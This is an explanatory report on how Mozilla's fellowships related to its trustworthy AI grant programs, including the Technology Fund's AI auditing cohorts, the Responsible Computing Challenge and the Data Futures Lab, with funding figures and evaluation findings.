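# How the Mozilla Fellowship Connected to Mozilla's Other Trustworthy AI Programs and to MozFest

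## The fellowship, the award programs and how Mozilla organized them

The Mozilla Foundation is the nonprofit side of Mozilla, whose commercial arm, the Mozilla Corporation, makes the Firefox web browser. The Foundation funds people and projects concerned with the social effects of the internet. Since 2019, a growing share of that money has gone to what it calls trustworthy AI, meaning artificial intelligence that respects human agency and whose makers are accountable for what it does. Part of the money pays individuals, called Mozilla Fellows, and part goes out as grants through a changing set of programs, which have often had their own themes and outside funders. Fellows and grantees worked on many of the same problems and met at MozFest, the Foundation's festival. How much other contact they had depended largely on how the Foundation organized its staff and funding.

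The Mozilla Foundation pays a Mozilla Fellow for a fixed period to do research, advocacy or technical work, alone or inside a host organization. An awardee is a person, team or organization that receives a grant for a defined project. According to the Foundation, fellowships put the person before the project, and awards do the reverse. The Foundation hoped fellowships would produce future leaders of the field and awards would produce finished work. Fellows recruited in a cohort, a group that starts together, served 10 to 12 months, and others served one to two years or more. Awards ran for 6 to 18 months. Fellowships that ended in 2019 cost $117,000 on average, compared with $63,000 for that year's awards. The ranges overlap heavily. Both could exceed $150,000, and individuals could hold awards, so a researcher with $100,000 for a year's work might have been either a fellow or an awardee.

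### From newsroom placements to a single department

In 2011 Mozilla and the Knight Foundation placed the first Mozilla Fellows, who were designers and technologists, at the New York Times, the Guardian, Al Jazeera and other news outlets that were struggling to adapt to the web. Fellowships in science and education followed, according to the Mozilla Foundation's history of the program. Mozilla developed its grant programs separately. The Hive Learning Networks, which Mozilla set up with the MacArthur Foundation in New York, Chicago and Toronto, supported local education groups until 2017. The Gigabit Community Fund, begun in 2014, paid for educational technology that used very fast internet connections.

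The Open Web Fellows program of 2015 introduced a model that Mozilla still uses, placing experienced people inside internet freedom organizations. Some of these fellows had left large technology companies. The Ford Foundation wanted technologists who could prepare civil society organizations for digital threats and opportunities. Hosts over the years included Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation. After the program's successful start, people at the Mozilla Foundation discussed phasing out grants to organizations and paying only individuals. Some staff and funders objected because they wanted a way to support projects with several people or a changing team. The Mozilla Foundation kept the grants, and in 2017 it put the fellowship and grant teams under one director and named the combined program Fellowships and Awards.

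Mozilla still recruited fellows by subject after the merger. In August 2018, it announced 25 new fellows from more than ten countries, in openness, science and technology policy (Mozilla, 2018).

Four grant programs came to carry the trustworthy AI label, the earliest from 2018:

- The Creative Media Awards supported artists who show the public how technology affects daily life, and the Mozilla Foundation's newsletter for December 2020 and January 2021 featured a new awardee's work on facial recognition.
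- The Responsible Computer Science Challenge, later the Responsible Computing Challenge, paid for university teaching that joins computing to ethics and the humanities, with $2,225,000 for 15 American curricula in a round that Mozilla (2023) announced in October of that year.
- The Data Futures Lab backed organizations with alternative ways of handling data, and early in 2022 the Mozilla Foundation (2022) reported four additions to it at $100,000 each.
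- The Mozilla Technology Fund supported technical projects, beginning with a 2022 cohort on bias and transparency in AI, which the Mozilla Foundation describes as its first.

### The 2019 goal and the money

In 2019, the Foundation adopted trustworthy AI as its goal in a theory of change, a planning document that ties an organization's activities to the results it wants. Its 2016 strategy had aimed to build a movement for "internet health". One staff member said the hope at that time was to move away from being "very funder driven" and toward designing programs with funders as equals.

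By the Mozilla Foundation's count, which excludes projects connected to sponsorship, work that advanced the AI goal received 35% of fellowship and award money in 2019 ($3,448,954) and 63% in 2020 ($4,482,477). Spending on AI work rose by about 30%, while the percentages imply that total spending fell from roughly $9.9 million to $7.1 million. Most of the increase in AI's share therefore came from cuts to other work. The share rose to 66% in 2021, but of a much smaller total, in a year when Mozilla had paused most of its programs.

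The same analysis also gives a figure of 21% for 2020, which covers only projects whose primary issue was trustworthy AI. Each project had one primary-issue tag, so a project chiefly about privacy could advance the AI goal and count toward the 63% but not the 21%. The narrower share had been zero in 2015. Digital inclusion's share of investment fell from 42% before 2016 to 17% by 2020.

Neither percentage measures contact between the people Mozilla paid. A fellow and a grantee could both count toward the 63% without ever meeting.

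### The 2021 evaluation

The fullest evidence on how the programs related to one another is an evaluation that the Mozilla Foundation published on October 4, 2021. J. Bob Alotta, vice president of Global Programs since November 2019, had recruited Hanan Elmasu in August 2020 to direct Fellowships and Awards. In November 2020 the two commissioned the evaluation from Simply Secure, a design nonprofit since renamed Superbloom. The Ford Foundation paid for it, as Mozilla acknowledged at the launch. Ford had helped create the Open Web Fellows and so had an interest in the findings, but the bluntness of the published criticism suggests that Ford's interest did little to soften it. Two outside consultants, Ayana Byrd and Kenrya Rankin, added a history of the program and an account of its impact.

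The study covers the beginning of 2016 to mid-2020, during which the Foundation went through three strategic plans, as Byrd and Rankin noted in *Executive Summary* (2021). Simply Secure read internal documents and program data, ran three anonymous surveys and held 47 anonymous interviews. The surveys received 84 responses, 62 from fellows and awardees, 15 from the wider Mozilla community and 7 from host organizations. Superbloom also describes workshops where staff and community members discussed early findings.

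The evaluation's preface reports 52 interviews. Mozilla Foundation's *Evaluation Process* (2021) lists 47 interviewees by region but 52 by role: 22 fellows and awardees, 13 Foundation staff, 2 Corporation staff, and 15 funders and others from the field. Some people, such as a former fellow who had joined the staff, likely had two roles and were counted twice in the preface. The extra five could instead come from interviews that Byrd and Rankin held on their own.

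The sample leans toward fellows and toward North America. The interviewees included 18 fellows and only 5 awardees (one person had been both), and 32 of the 47 came from North America. People chose whether to take part, Mozilla's contact details for past participants had gaps, and some programs had nobody in the sample. Of the 62 fellows and awardees who answered the survey, 18 had been in programs that Mozilla had since closed. The Technology Fund had no awardees until 2022, so the evaluators could describe the department that later ran it but not the Fund itself.

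### What kept the programs apart

Outside funders usually paid for particular projects, and the Foundation had little money for work that connected them. Programs and their staff became divided according to their funding. According to the Mozilla Foundation's chapter on strategy and staffing, program officers, who were each responsible for particular programs, came to share few resources or ideas and grew protective of their own work. For about 40% of the period, the department had neither a vice president nor a director, so nobody was well placed to connect the programs.

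Some participants thought the walls between tracks were unnecessary and would have liked to work with fellows from other disciplines. Mozilla Foundation's evaluation *Program Structure* (2021) reports that others did not know what their peers were working on, although those who got to share their projects with other grantees enjoyed it. Some cohorts had to organize their own joint activities and look for funding, as with a summit of science fellows and a policy tour, each within a single field.

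Staff disagreed about whether and how fellowships and awards differed. *Key Opportunities* (2021) reported that, four years after the merger, many still felt the two ran as "parallel paths". Staff had discussed giving the department a name that dropped the distinction and letting program staff choose whichever form of funding suited the result they wanted. They had also discussed whether the teams belonged together at all. One practical reason to keep both was that awards could move quickly. When the pandemic began, Mozilla's grant program for open source software set up a fund for COVID-19 projects in six weeks, which a fellowship, with its long recruitment, could hardly have done. That speed is a reason to keep awards, but it does little to justify separating awardees from fellows.

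Fellows and awardees across programs praised and complained about largely the same things. Mozilla Foundation's *Participant Experience* (2021) concluded that the programs had more in common than the team acknowledged, and that managing them separately led staff to treat shared problems as the problems of one program. The evidence supports only part of this. The evaluators had planned to compare hosted fellows with independent ones, and one type of award with another, but their sample was too small to do so properly. They did hear that people in different programs valued time, money, travel and the company of peers, and that many wanted clearer expectations. These findings are good grounds for giving everyone the same support, but they don't show whether a fellow in one program would have had much to offer a grantee in another.

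Fellows informally influenced the Foundation itself. Staff said that fellows often supplied expertise the Foundation lacked or could not pay for in-house, and some thought it relied on them too much. Senior Fellows were experienced fellows, some of them independent researchers and others appointed to help lead a Mozilla program. In the evaluation period they were often appointed individually, outside any cohort, and executives sometimes asked for a particular person for reasons unclear to staff. Senior Fellows might have seemed natural advisers to grantees, but they said that Mozilla had passed up the chance to use them as mentors and that they missed the "full" fellowship experience. Other participants suspected favoritism, and some wondered what Senior Fellows did.

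### Management's answer and the Senior Fellows of 2022

Alotta and Elmasu responded to the evaluation in *Management Response* (2021), an interview with Byrd and Rankin published with it. Alotta said the Foundation would keep appointing individual fellows but would treat them as one cohort "regardless of the kind of fellowship". Alotta gave the Data Futures Lab, whose grantees already worked as a cohort, as an example of programs and methods that could fit together. Elmasu promised an alumni program, more technical staff, and support during and after a grant.

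This answers the complaints about isolation fairly directly. It does less about the parallel paths, since fellows and grantees are still in separate cohorts, and Alotta and Elmasu did not commit to any of the options that staff had discussed for the department. They also did not propose the evaluators' suggested remedy for funder-led programs, a pool of unrestricted money that Mozilla could spend according to its own strategy.

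Mozilla first applied the new approach when it recruited Senior Fellows for 2022. For the first time there was a job description, which several Mozilla teams wrote with current and former fellows. The focus areas followed the Mozilla Foundation's goals, and applicants could propose their own timelines. Senior Fellows were to work as a group, both on projects shared with Mozilla staff and on their own. Seven joined early in 2022. There were two programs, Senior Fellows in Trustworthy AI and Senior Fellows in Tech Policy. The Foundation wrote in 2023 that it had wanted "a cohort greater than the sum of its parts", whose members would exchange ideas, code and strategies.

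That review of the first 18 months or so covers eleven people on several continents, working on subjects from racism in dating apps to AI policy in Africa. It offers little evidence that they worked together as a cohort. Nearly everything it lists is one person's book, paper, campaign or workshop. The only joint work it lists by two Mozilla fellows is a magazine article by Abeba Birhane, a Senior Fellow who studied AI training data, and Deborah Raji, a Mozilla Fellow who worked on AI accountability. Fellows may well have helped each other without publishing together, but the review includes no example of a Senior Fellow advising one of Mozilla's grantees.

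### After the cuts of 2024

In November 2024 the Foundation cut its staff by 30%. Brandon Borrman, Mozilla's vice president of communications, told Silicon Republic that this meant ending "some of the work we have historically pursued" (*Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure*, 2024). He would not say how many jobs were cut. TechCrunch, which broke the news, put the staff at close to 120, a figure repeated in Beschizza's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30% of staff, winds up advocacy division* (2024). That would suggest a cut of about 36 people.

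Quinn reports in *Mozilla Foundation Axes Staff, Halting Advocacy Efforts* that executive director Nabiha Syed told employees by email that the advocacy and global programs divisions were "no longer a part of our structure". Borrman then told Engadget (2024) that Mozilla had not dropped advocacy and was rethinking how to do it. The global programs division mattered more to fellows and grantees, because Alotta had overseen Fellowships and Awards there.

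The fellowship continued after the division ended. Mozilla Foundation's *Supporting tech's next leaders* lists eleven fellows for 2025, including Kristophina Shilongo of Namibia, a former Senior Fellow in Tech Policy. Another of the eleven, Thiane Neves Barros of Brazil, also appears in the 2024–2026 cohort of Mozilla Foundation's *Tech + Society Fellowship*, which places fellows with organizations in their home countries, so at least one of the 2025 appointments began under the older program.

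The fate of the four grant programs is less clear, because "some of the work" could refer to any of them. The Mozilla Foundation continued making grants under new headings, and planned to open applications in early 2026 for awards to projects that use AI to improve democratic participation. It also kept working with artists. In November 2026, it and the Doris Duke Foundation held a gathering in Detroit, which the Mozilla Foundation announced in *Detroit to Host First Gathering of Artists Reimagining the Future of Technology* (2026).

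The 2026 fellowship has up to ten places in two tracks. Embedded Fellows, whom Mozilla describes as rising technologists, work on a problem that a host organization sets and receive $100,000 ($75,000 as a stipend and $25,000 for the project). The seven prospective hosts include the investigative group Bellingcat, the Arab Reform Initiative and the Unitary Foundation, which develops open source quantum computing tools. Independent Fellows, who already have a record of leading their own work, choose their own project and receive $125,000, including a $100,000 stipend.

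Mozilla Foundation's *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations* lists six focus areas, including auditing AI systems and "democratizing data", which are close to the subjects of the Technology Fund and the Data Futures Lab. Fellows agree to lead a project, take part in their cohort and the wider Mozilla community, and share what they know, but their duties do not include work on a grant program. In 2021, Mozilla also asked its Senior Fellows to work with its staff on joint projects.

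Mozilla took nominations from November 9, 2025 to January 30, 2026 and promised to announce the appointments in June. The names of the 2026 fellows remain unconfirmed. Open Supply Hub, a host organization and nonprofit that maps global supply chains, wrote in *Where We Go From Here* (2025) that Mozilla had selected it as a partner. It expected its fellow, whom it did not name, to help make supply chain data easier for grassroots union organizers to use.

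## Fellows who shaped or ran grant programs: AI auditing tools and computer science teaching

Earlier fellows played a large part in two grant programs, though the 2026 fellowship gives fellows no duties on such programs. They helped choose which open source tools the Mozilla Technology Fund would pay for, and they helped manage the Responsible Computer Science Challenge, which paid universities to teach ethics alongside programming.

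### The Technology Fund's first cohort

Mozilla launched the Technology Fund on October 7, 2021, three days after it published the evaluation of its fellowships and awards. The fund offered $300,000, in awards of up to $50,000, for open source projects that would help watchdogs examine AI systems and the companies that design them. The Mozilla Foundation (2021) promised awardees 12 months as a cohort, with access to fellows and staff working on the same issues. It named only one fellow, Deborah (Deb) Raji, and cited her research as related work.

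Five projects won awards. Fair EVA looked for bias in voice recognition, Algowritten dealt with sexism in AI-generated writing, and TheirTok and the TikTok Observatory examined what TikTok shows its users. MAKHNO was a joint project of three groups, including Tracking.Exposed, which also ran the TikTok Observatory.

A committee of four selected the projects that received grants, according to the Mozilla Foundation's records of the cohort. Two members were Mozilla researchers, one was Johann Diedrick, an artist who had held a Creative Media Award, and the fourth was Raji, a Mozilla Fellow. The records list Raji's affiliation as the University of California, Berkeley, so Raji may have served as an outside expert and not as part of the fellowship.

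### How auditing became the 2023 theme

For the second cohort, Mozilla narrowed the Fund to tools for auditing AI, which it defined broadly to include datasets, software, crowdsourcing tools and documentation templates. Applications opened on September 6, 2022. In the announcement, Mehan Jayasuriya, the senior program officer who ran the Fund, said that Mozilla had worked closely with researchers and fellows, including Raji and Abeba Birhane, to identify auditing tools as a fast-moving area that was short of money (Mozilla Foundation, 2022).

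Both had relevant experience. Raji had been studying the obstacles to audits since 2020, first as a fellow of the Algorithmic Justice League. Mozilla's *An Expanding Ecosystem* lists Birhane as a Senior Fellow in trustworthy AI for 2022–2023. She compared two large datasets used to train generative AI models and found hateful content in them.

Jayasuriya (2024), in *What's Ahead*, described a larger role for the fellows, writing that Mozilla had designed both the call for proposals and the cohort with researchers like Raji and Birhane. Mozilla's experience with the first cohort had also pointed toward auditing. Jayasuriya gave both accounts and was well placed to know, though neither explains who wrote the criteria or had the final say. They are still good evidence that fellows influenced a decision about grants totaling $400,000.

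### Raji's survey of audit tools

Raji's own project at Mozilla, the Open Source Audit Tooling initiative (OAT), began in February 2022, seven months before the Fund's call. In the launch post, Raji defined audits as evaluations "with an expectation for accountability". By this definition, measuring how often a system makes mistakes counts as an audit only if it helps someone challenge the people responsible, who might then redesign or withdraw the product.

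Internal auditors, who work for the company or under contract to it, tend to have full access to a system before its release. External auditors, such as journalists, academics and regulators, usually have to judge it from outside. Raji argued that both groups lacked suitable tools. Auditors often worked in isolation, writing their own software or using mainstream products that did little to help them hold anyone accountable.

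The Mozilla Foundation planned the initiative in three phases. Raji would first survey and categorize the existing tools. The second phase would consider ways to fill the gaps, including a public challenge for developers and a Mozilla hub for tools and datasets. The third would put the best ideas into practice. The Fund's 2022 call offered developers money to build audit tools, which served much of the purpose of a public challenge.

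The survey led to a searchable public database and a paper. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogs 390 tools and draws on interviews with 35 people who conduct audits or build audit tools. Raji and Birhane, two of its five authors, both listed the Mozilla Foundation as an affiliation.

The team began in August 2022 by looking for tools in audit studies, news articles, government reports, legal case files and existing lists. It found 148 and sorted them into 21 categories. It then searched Google and GitHub for more examples in the categories with fewer tools and followed references from one tool to another. These searches added 181 tools by October, and the team had added another 61 by September 2023. It revised the categories as it went and finally arranged them by seven stages of an audit.

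| Stage | What the tools help auditors do | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems to audit and harms to investigate | 43 |
| Standards identification and management | Decide what to judge a system against | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Get controlled access to a company's model or data | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence without relying on that access | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Measure and explain a system's behavior | 116 |
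| Audit communication | Present the results to a wider audience | 2 |
| Advocacy | Organize a response to the harms found | 13 |

These counts add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages. Elsewhere the paper gives slightly higher figures for most stages, but the pattern is the same. Most tools help auditors set standards or measure performance, and few help them find harms or act on the results. Many of the standards tools were statements of principle, and only 8% of the tools in that stage included any code or data.

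The interviews suggest that access to data was a more pressing problem than a shortage of evaluation software. "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data," said one auditor at a civil society group. For-profit companies had built 75% of the tools for controlled access, and only a quarter of those were open source. Of the tools for collecting data from outside, 74% were open source, but they took effort to maintain. A journalist described having to customize and keep repairing scrapers, which are programs that copy information from websites.

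The team recruited interviewees mainly through its own contacts. It held 22 of its 27 interviews with people in North America and the other five with people in Europe, and it found mostly English-language tools. The study is therefore a better guide to what auditors lack in the West than elsewhere.

The study came too late to be the reason the Fund chose its theme. The researchers had begun collecting tools only a month before Mozilla opened applications, so Raji and Birhane probably based their advice to Mozilla on what they already knew about the field.

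### The eight audit projects

The Mozilla Foundation (2023) announced the cohort on March 3, with up to $50,000 for each project. Four of the eight helped people document, test or assess AI systems:

- Reward Reports documented how a system behaved over time and compared this with what its designers had expected.
- Evaluation Harness tested large language models, and its team planned to add human judgments of summaries in several languages.
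- Zeno, from Carnegie Mellon University, let people examine a model's behavior through an interactive interface.
- AI Risk Checklists aimed to give the public an open version of the checklists that commercial auditors keep confidential.

The other four, CrossOver, Countering Tenant Screening, AI Forensics and Gigbox, gathered evidence from outside. CrossOver used devices in volunteers' homes to simulate users of large platforms, then compared the content those simulated users received with data from the platforms. It planned to add 14 devices in seven French-speaking countries. Countering Tenant Screening set out to collect screening reports and the experiences of people landlords had turned down.

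Half the cohort worked at the two stages where Ojewale and colleagues later counted the most tools. A stage with many tools can still lack good ones, and auditors in the study complained that existing standards were too vague or focused too narrowly on fairness. But none of the eight projects was mainly a tool for communicating results, the stage with the fewest tools.

AI Forensics received support in both years. Jayasuriya describes it as a project from the 2022 cohort, although the records for that year list nothing under that name. The closest match is the TikTok Observatory. By 2023, the AI Forensics team had spent more than seven years investigating recommendation systems, the software that chooses what a social media user sees next. It had released most of its tools as free software, but other researchers struggled to use them because the code was poorly documented and not tested enough.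 Auditors also raised the problem of tools in the interviews, where they described adapting them or building their own for each investigation. The second award was for turning the team's code into a toolkit for studying TikTok and YouTube, which the team planned to promote to researchers in the global south. In August 2024, Jayasuriya wrote that the project had continued to build on its earlier successes.

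Gigbox came from the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, which investigates the algorithms of companies such as Uber and DoorDash. A driver can see the jobs and pay that an app offers them but not what it offers other drivers, and the companies control the full records. The Observatory therefore had workers collect data among their peers, so that they and their allies could look for patterns across many people. Ojewale and colleagues list Gigbox as an example of an advocacy tool, one of the smallest categories in their survey, although the award was for collecting data.

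Mozilla said in both the call and the announcement that the projects would contribute to "the learnings and community" of Raji's initiative. The study contains some signs of a connection. Besides Gigbox, its examples include Tracking Exposed and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harm reports that the Risk Checklists team was building on. But Raji's team could have found these tools through its searches, without working with the people who made them. Awardees may also have been among the interviewees, who included tool builders and could choose to remain anonymous.

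### From auditing to democracy

In 2024, Mozilla shifted the Technology Fund's focus to environmental justice. It gave $50,000 each to ten projects on AI's environmental effects or its possible uses in protecting the environment, bringing the Fund's awards over three years to more than $1 million. Jayasuriya does not credit any fellow with this choice. Raji and Birhane were no longer fellows by then. Mozilla Foundation's 2023 newsletter *Mozilla Fellowship Awards News October November* lists both as alumni. Their influence seems to have come from their expertise in auditing rather than from any permanent role for fellows in running the Fund.

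The Foundation now supports similar projects through an Incubator launched in November 2025. One of the Incubator's first four projects was a tool from Argentina that lets communities expose bias in language models, so funding for auditing did not end with the 2023 cohort. In *Good tech needs more runway* (2025), the Mozilla Foundation promised $50,000 to each of ten projects in the next round, Democracy x AI, and another $250,000 to each of two finalists. Mozilla Foundation's *Democracy x AI Cohort* reports 1,073 applications from 114 countries, with particularly strong competition in several areas, including auditing AI systems.

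Birhane is also one of four members of the Incubator's advisory committee. The Mozilla Foundation says these advisers meet and mentor the teams and comment on the program's design. Birhane gave similar advice in 2022, but now does so as a former fellow. Mozilla has not described a comparable role for current fellows.

### The Responsible Computer Science Challenge

Fellows had a more formal role in the Challenge from its launch in October 2018. Omidyar Network, Mozilla, Schmidt Futures and Craig Newmark Philanthropies offered up to $3.5 million to American colleges that built ethics into their undergraduate computer science courses. According to Mozilla's *Announcing a Competition for Ethics in Computer Science*, the first stage offered up to $150,000 to develop and test an idea. The second, planned for summer 2020, offered up to $200,000 to spread the most promising ideas.

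The first stage awarded $2.4 million to 17 initiatives, according to Mozilla's *$2.4 Million in Prizes for Schools Teaching Ethics Alongside Computer Science*. Georgia Tech planned role-playing exercises about the public effects of new technologies such as facial recognition. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County, planned "red teams" to look for harm that students' projects might cause. Harvard expanded a program in which philosophers and computer scientists wrote teaching modules together.

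When the grantees met in November 2022, the Mozilla Foundation reported that they had created more than 100 classes for over 15,000 students. But in its account of the separate projects, the Foundation said Berkeley alone had reached 20,000. It may have counted different things or used an older total for the group. It also gave 15,000 as the total for the United States in August 2023 and for the whole world in June 2024, so the figure is a poor measure of the program's later growth.

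Some changes at individual universities could outlast the grants. Northeastern made two permanent hires to keep teaching its ethics modules, and Haverford reorganized its core courses on data structures and algorithms. There is less evidence of what students learned. Researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, found that students recognized how technology can put people at risk because of their race or gender, but struggled to decide who was responsible and how to reduce the harm.

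### The fellows who led it

Kathy Pham, a computer scientist and Mozilla Fellow who had worked at Google and in the White House's digital service, co-led the Challenge from 2018 with Yoav Schlesinger of Omidyar Network. Mozilla said Pham would work closely with applicants and winners. Outside judges chose the projects, so she did not have the formal say over individual grants that Raji had at the Technology Fund.

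Crystal Lee, a doctoral candidate at MIT, later became Senior Fellow in Responsible Computer Science. The Mozilla Foundation announced that Lee would co-lead the Challenge "into 2022 and beyond". Lee wanted to involve more humanities departments and more regions of the world. In August 2022, Mozilla announced plans to expand the program to Kenya and India with funding from USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency. The Mellon Foundation, a major supporter of the humanities, also became a funder. Both developments fit Lee's aims, though others may have been responsible for them.

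As the program spread, Mozilla appointed fellows to lead it in individual countries. The Mozilla Foundation (2022) announced on December 1 that it had hired Chao Mbogho, a Kenyan computer scientist, as a community fellow to lead its work in Kenya. Mbogho was to help teachers develop and test courses, while Mozilla and USAID planned ten grants there. The program soon took its present name, the Responsible Computing Challenge, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Fellowship Awards News December January*.

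By mid-2023, Jibu Elias, a specialist in AI ethics, was the program's fellow in India, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Fellowship Awards News June July*. In Mozilla Foundation's *The Responsible Computing Challenge Announces First Awardees in India* (2024), Elias appears as country lead. Judges again selected the recipients in that round, and nine universities received $25,000 each. Elias later described some of the students' work in MIT Sloan Management Review India's *India's AI Advantage Starts in the Classroom, Not the Cloud*. One tool let physiotherapy students practice diagnosis over WhatsApp, and another made web pages easier to use for people with dyslexia or visual impairments.

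In August 2023, the Mozilla Foundation appointed Ziyaad Bhorat, a South African political theorist, to support faculty in the United States who were adding ethics to their courses (Mozilla Foundation, 2023). He later became country lead for the United States and South Africa.

A fellow in this program was more someone doing a job for Mozilla than an independent researcher. Mozilla Foundation's *Responsible Computing Challenge* describes the team as a mix of fellows and staff, and lists Steven Azeka, a staff member, as program lead. Mbogho, Elias and Bhorat worked on one program whose goals Mozilla and its funders had largely set, whereas Raji had her own initiative that happened to suit a grant program.

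These fellows still had careers outside Mozilla. Pham taught at Harvard, Lee was finishing a doctorate and Mbogho ran a mentoring organization for technology students. In 2023, Mbogho and Elias also took up fellowships on responsible AI at the Stimson Center, a policy research institute. Mozilla's announcements do not give the length of the fellows' appointments at Mozilla, but Mbogho was still on the team in 2024, more than a year after joining. The fellows brought their own expertise and contacts, and unlike the Technology Fund's advisers, they had continuing responsibility for helping grantees.

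Mozilla Foundation's *Responsible Computing Challenge funding opportunity* describes a third American cohort for 2026, which Mozilla and the Mellon Foundation would fund jointly. They expected to choose ten universities and give each up to $125,000 over two years for courses that connect computing with the humanities and social sciences.

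## The Data Futures Lab and the Creative Media Awards: advice, shared themes and joint funding

Fellows had looser ties to the Data Futures Lab and the Creative Media Awards. They contributed to the Lab's early research and helped choose award winners. There is much less evidence that they later worked with the people who received funding.

### What the Lab funded

Companies hold much of the data that people produce online and usually decide who may use it. Privacy laws give individuals some rights, but one person has little bargaining power against a large platform. The Lab supported better data stewardship, meaning the collection, holding and sharing of data on behalf of the people it concerns. Champika Fernando, the Lab's former director, said the Lab aimed to fund experiments that private companies had little incentive to try, according to Siegel Family Endowment's November 2024 case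 study, *Building a Human-Centric Data Economy*.

The Data Futures Lab gave prototype grants of up to $100,000 to organizations developing a service, and infrastructure grants that paid for tools, standards and licenses others could reuse. Mozilla Foundation's *Data Futures Lab* lists 12 prototype grants and eight infrastructure grants. This matches Siegel's count of 20 projects between 2021 and 2024, for which Siegel gives a total of $1.5 million. Consumer Reports, the American consumer organization, received one grant of each kind. The Lab's open calls drew 383 proposals.

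One prototype grant went to the Drivers Cooperative, a driver-owned ride-hailing company in New York. Its co-founder Erik Forman found that drivers cared more about steady pay than about owning their data. The cooperative therefore wrote its own payment algorithm for a pilot that guaranteed drivers $30 an hour before expenses. It also set up an elected board to settle customer disputes, so that drivers did not depend on software alone.

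Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, used an infrastructure grant to document a license for Indigenous data. The station had built speech recognition tools from 300 hours of recordings and did not want outside companies to train their own models on the recordings. Under the license, people must ask permission to use the data, and anything they make from it must benefit the Māori.

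Mozilla's dates for the start of the Data Futures Lab differ because Mozilla announced it in 2020 but it became a working grant program in 2021. Mozilla Foundation's *Welcoming PLACE, Driver's Seat Coop, Drivers Coop and Digital Democracy* gives 2020, and its 2021 *Champika Fernando will lead Mozilla's Data Futures Lab* puts the launch in the previous fall. The Lab awarded its first three grants, worth $300,000 together, early in 2021. It held its official launch that March, according to the foundation's *A Data Futures Lab Update June*.

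By November 2024 the Lab no longer existed as a separate program. Siegel reported that the Foundation had adopted the Lab's approach to funding and support more widely. The case study did not link the closure to the Foundation's staff cuts that month. Siegel had funded the Lab, along with Luminate and Mozilla itself, so it had some reason to present the closure favorably.

Mozilla still works on data sharing. The Foundation has committed an initial $10 million to the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where communities can charge for their datasets and keep the whole fee, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June. Neither organization has described the platform as the Lab's successor.

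### The four fellows

The Mozilla Foundation listed four fellows under the Lab and told grantees that they would receive "direct support from Mozilla Fellows". Three had a background in data governance before the Lab made its first grant:

- Anouk Ruhaak, a political economist and software developer, designed data trusts, in which trustees manage data for a group of people. She had joined the research group AlgorithmWatch as a Mozilla Fellow in 2019, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Anouk Ruhaak*.
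- Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, had written about data trusts with the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. Her fellowship, which began in 2020, was on a different subject, the design of computer systems for morally difficult situations.
- Richard Whitt founded GLIAnet, a project on digital fiduciaries. These are intermediaries with a duty to act in a person's interests online, and they might include a personal AI that deals with companies on someone's behalf.
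- Brandi Geurkink had run Mozilla's campaign on YouTube's recommendations, in which volunteers shared data about the videos YouTube suggested to them. She became a Senior Fellow in 2022 and studied data donation as a way to hold platforms accountable.

Ruhaak had the closest connection. In March 2022, Mozilla Foundation's *Seven New Senior Fellows Selected to Help Fuel the Movement* described her, but not the other three, as "embedded in the Data Futures Lab".

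### How a data trust works

Ruhaak (2019), in *Data Trusts*, used Uber's customers to explain the idea. A customer who dislikes something Uber does can delete the app, but Uber will hardly notice. A trust would let customers act together:

1. They hand their data, or their legal rights over it, to a trustee for a stated purpose.
2. The trustee, who may be a person or an organization, takes on a fiduciary duty to the beneficiaries. This means putting their interests first and having no profit motive or competing interest in the data.
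3. The trustee decides whether Uber may use the data and on what terms.
4. If Uber breaks the terms, the trustee can withdraw access to everyone's data at once.

Ruhaak compared data trusts to trade unions. She preferred them to personal data stores, which keep data under each individual's control, because few people have the time or knowledge to judge every request.

The fourth step is the hardest. Uber collects data through its own app, so a trustee could threaten to withdraw it only if the law allowed this and Uber needed the data. Van Geuns and Brandusescu (2020), in *Shifting Power Through Data Governance*, also pointed out that trust law exists only in some countries and that nobody had settled how to hold trustees accountable. They could not find a good working example in their survey of the field, so they used OpenCorporates, a company database overseen by a trust, though they admitted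 that it did not quite fit.

Two of the Lab's grantees tested parts of the model. Worker Info Exchange, which helps drivers obtain their data from companies such as Uber, received a grant to prepare for a worker-led data trust. A court in Amsterdam confirmed that the group could request data on drivers' behalf, which is close to the model's first step. But in June 2021 the group was only beginning to discuss who should govern the data. PLACE, a mapping nonprofit, put data into a legal trust. The data were detailed images of cities, so PLACE did not have to persuade thousands of people to hand over rights to their personal information.

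### Advice to the Lab and support for its grantees

Fellows contributed to the Lab before it had any grantees. To help Mozilla plan the Lab, Van Geuns and Brandusescu compared seven approaches to data governance, drawing on more than 250 publications. They thanked 35 contributors, including Delacroix, Ruhaak and Whitt, but did not specify what each had done.

Ruhaak and Whitt also helped with a second study, *An Ecosystem Study of Alternative Data Governance* (Abazajian, 2021). Abazajian, who interviewed people from 20 organizations, thanked the two fellows and others for "informing and improving this work". She recommended that the Lab fund shared infrastructure and Indigenous-owned organizations, and the Lab later did both. Abazajian and the people she interviewed probably deserve more credit for this than any fellow, but Ruhaak and Whitt had a chance to comment on the plans.

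The research may also have helped the Lab find grantees. Driver's Seat, a cooperative that pools drivers' data, appeared as an example in the 2020 study and took part in Abazajian's interviews. It received a prototype grant in 2022.

It is harder to confirm that grantees received the promised help. In 2022 the Foundation offered them "access to Mozilla Fellows", and Mozilla Foundation's *The Data Futures Lab welcomes its 2024 Infrastructure Fund awardees* (2024) promised support and training from staff and fellows. The only fellow named in the 2024 announcement, Bogdana Rakova, had already finished her fellowship.

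Two grantees wrote about their awards without mentioning fellows. In *Signalboost is now part of Mozilla's DataFutures Lab* (2021), a co-founder of Signalboost, a messaging service for activists, looked forward to working with the other grantees. In *Digital Democracy named a member of the 2022 Mozilla Data Futures Lab*, Cartró Sabaté (2022) named the rest of the cohort. But both were writing at the start of their grants, when there was little support to describe.

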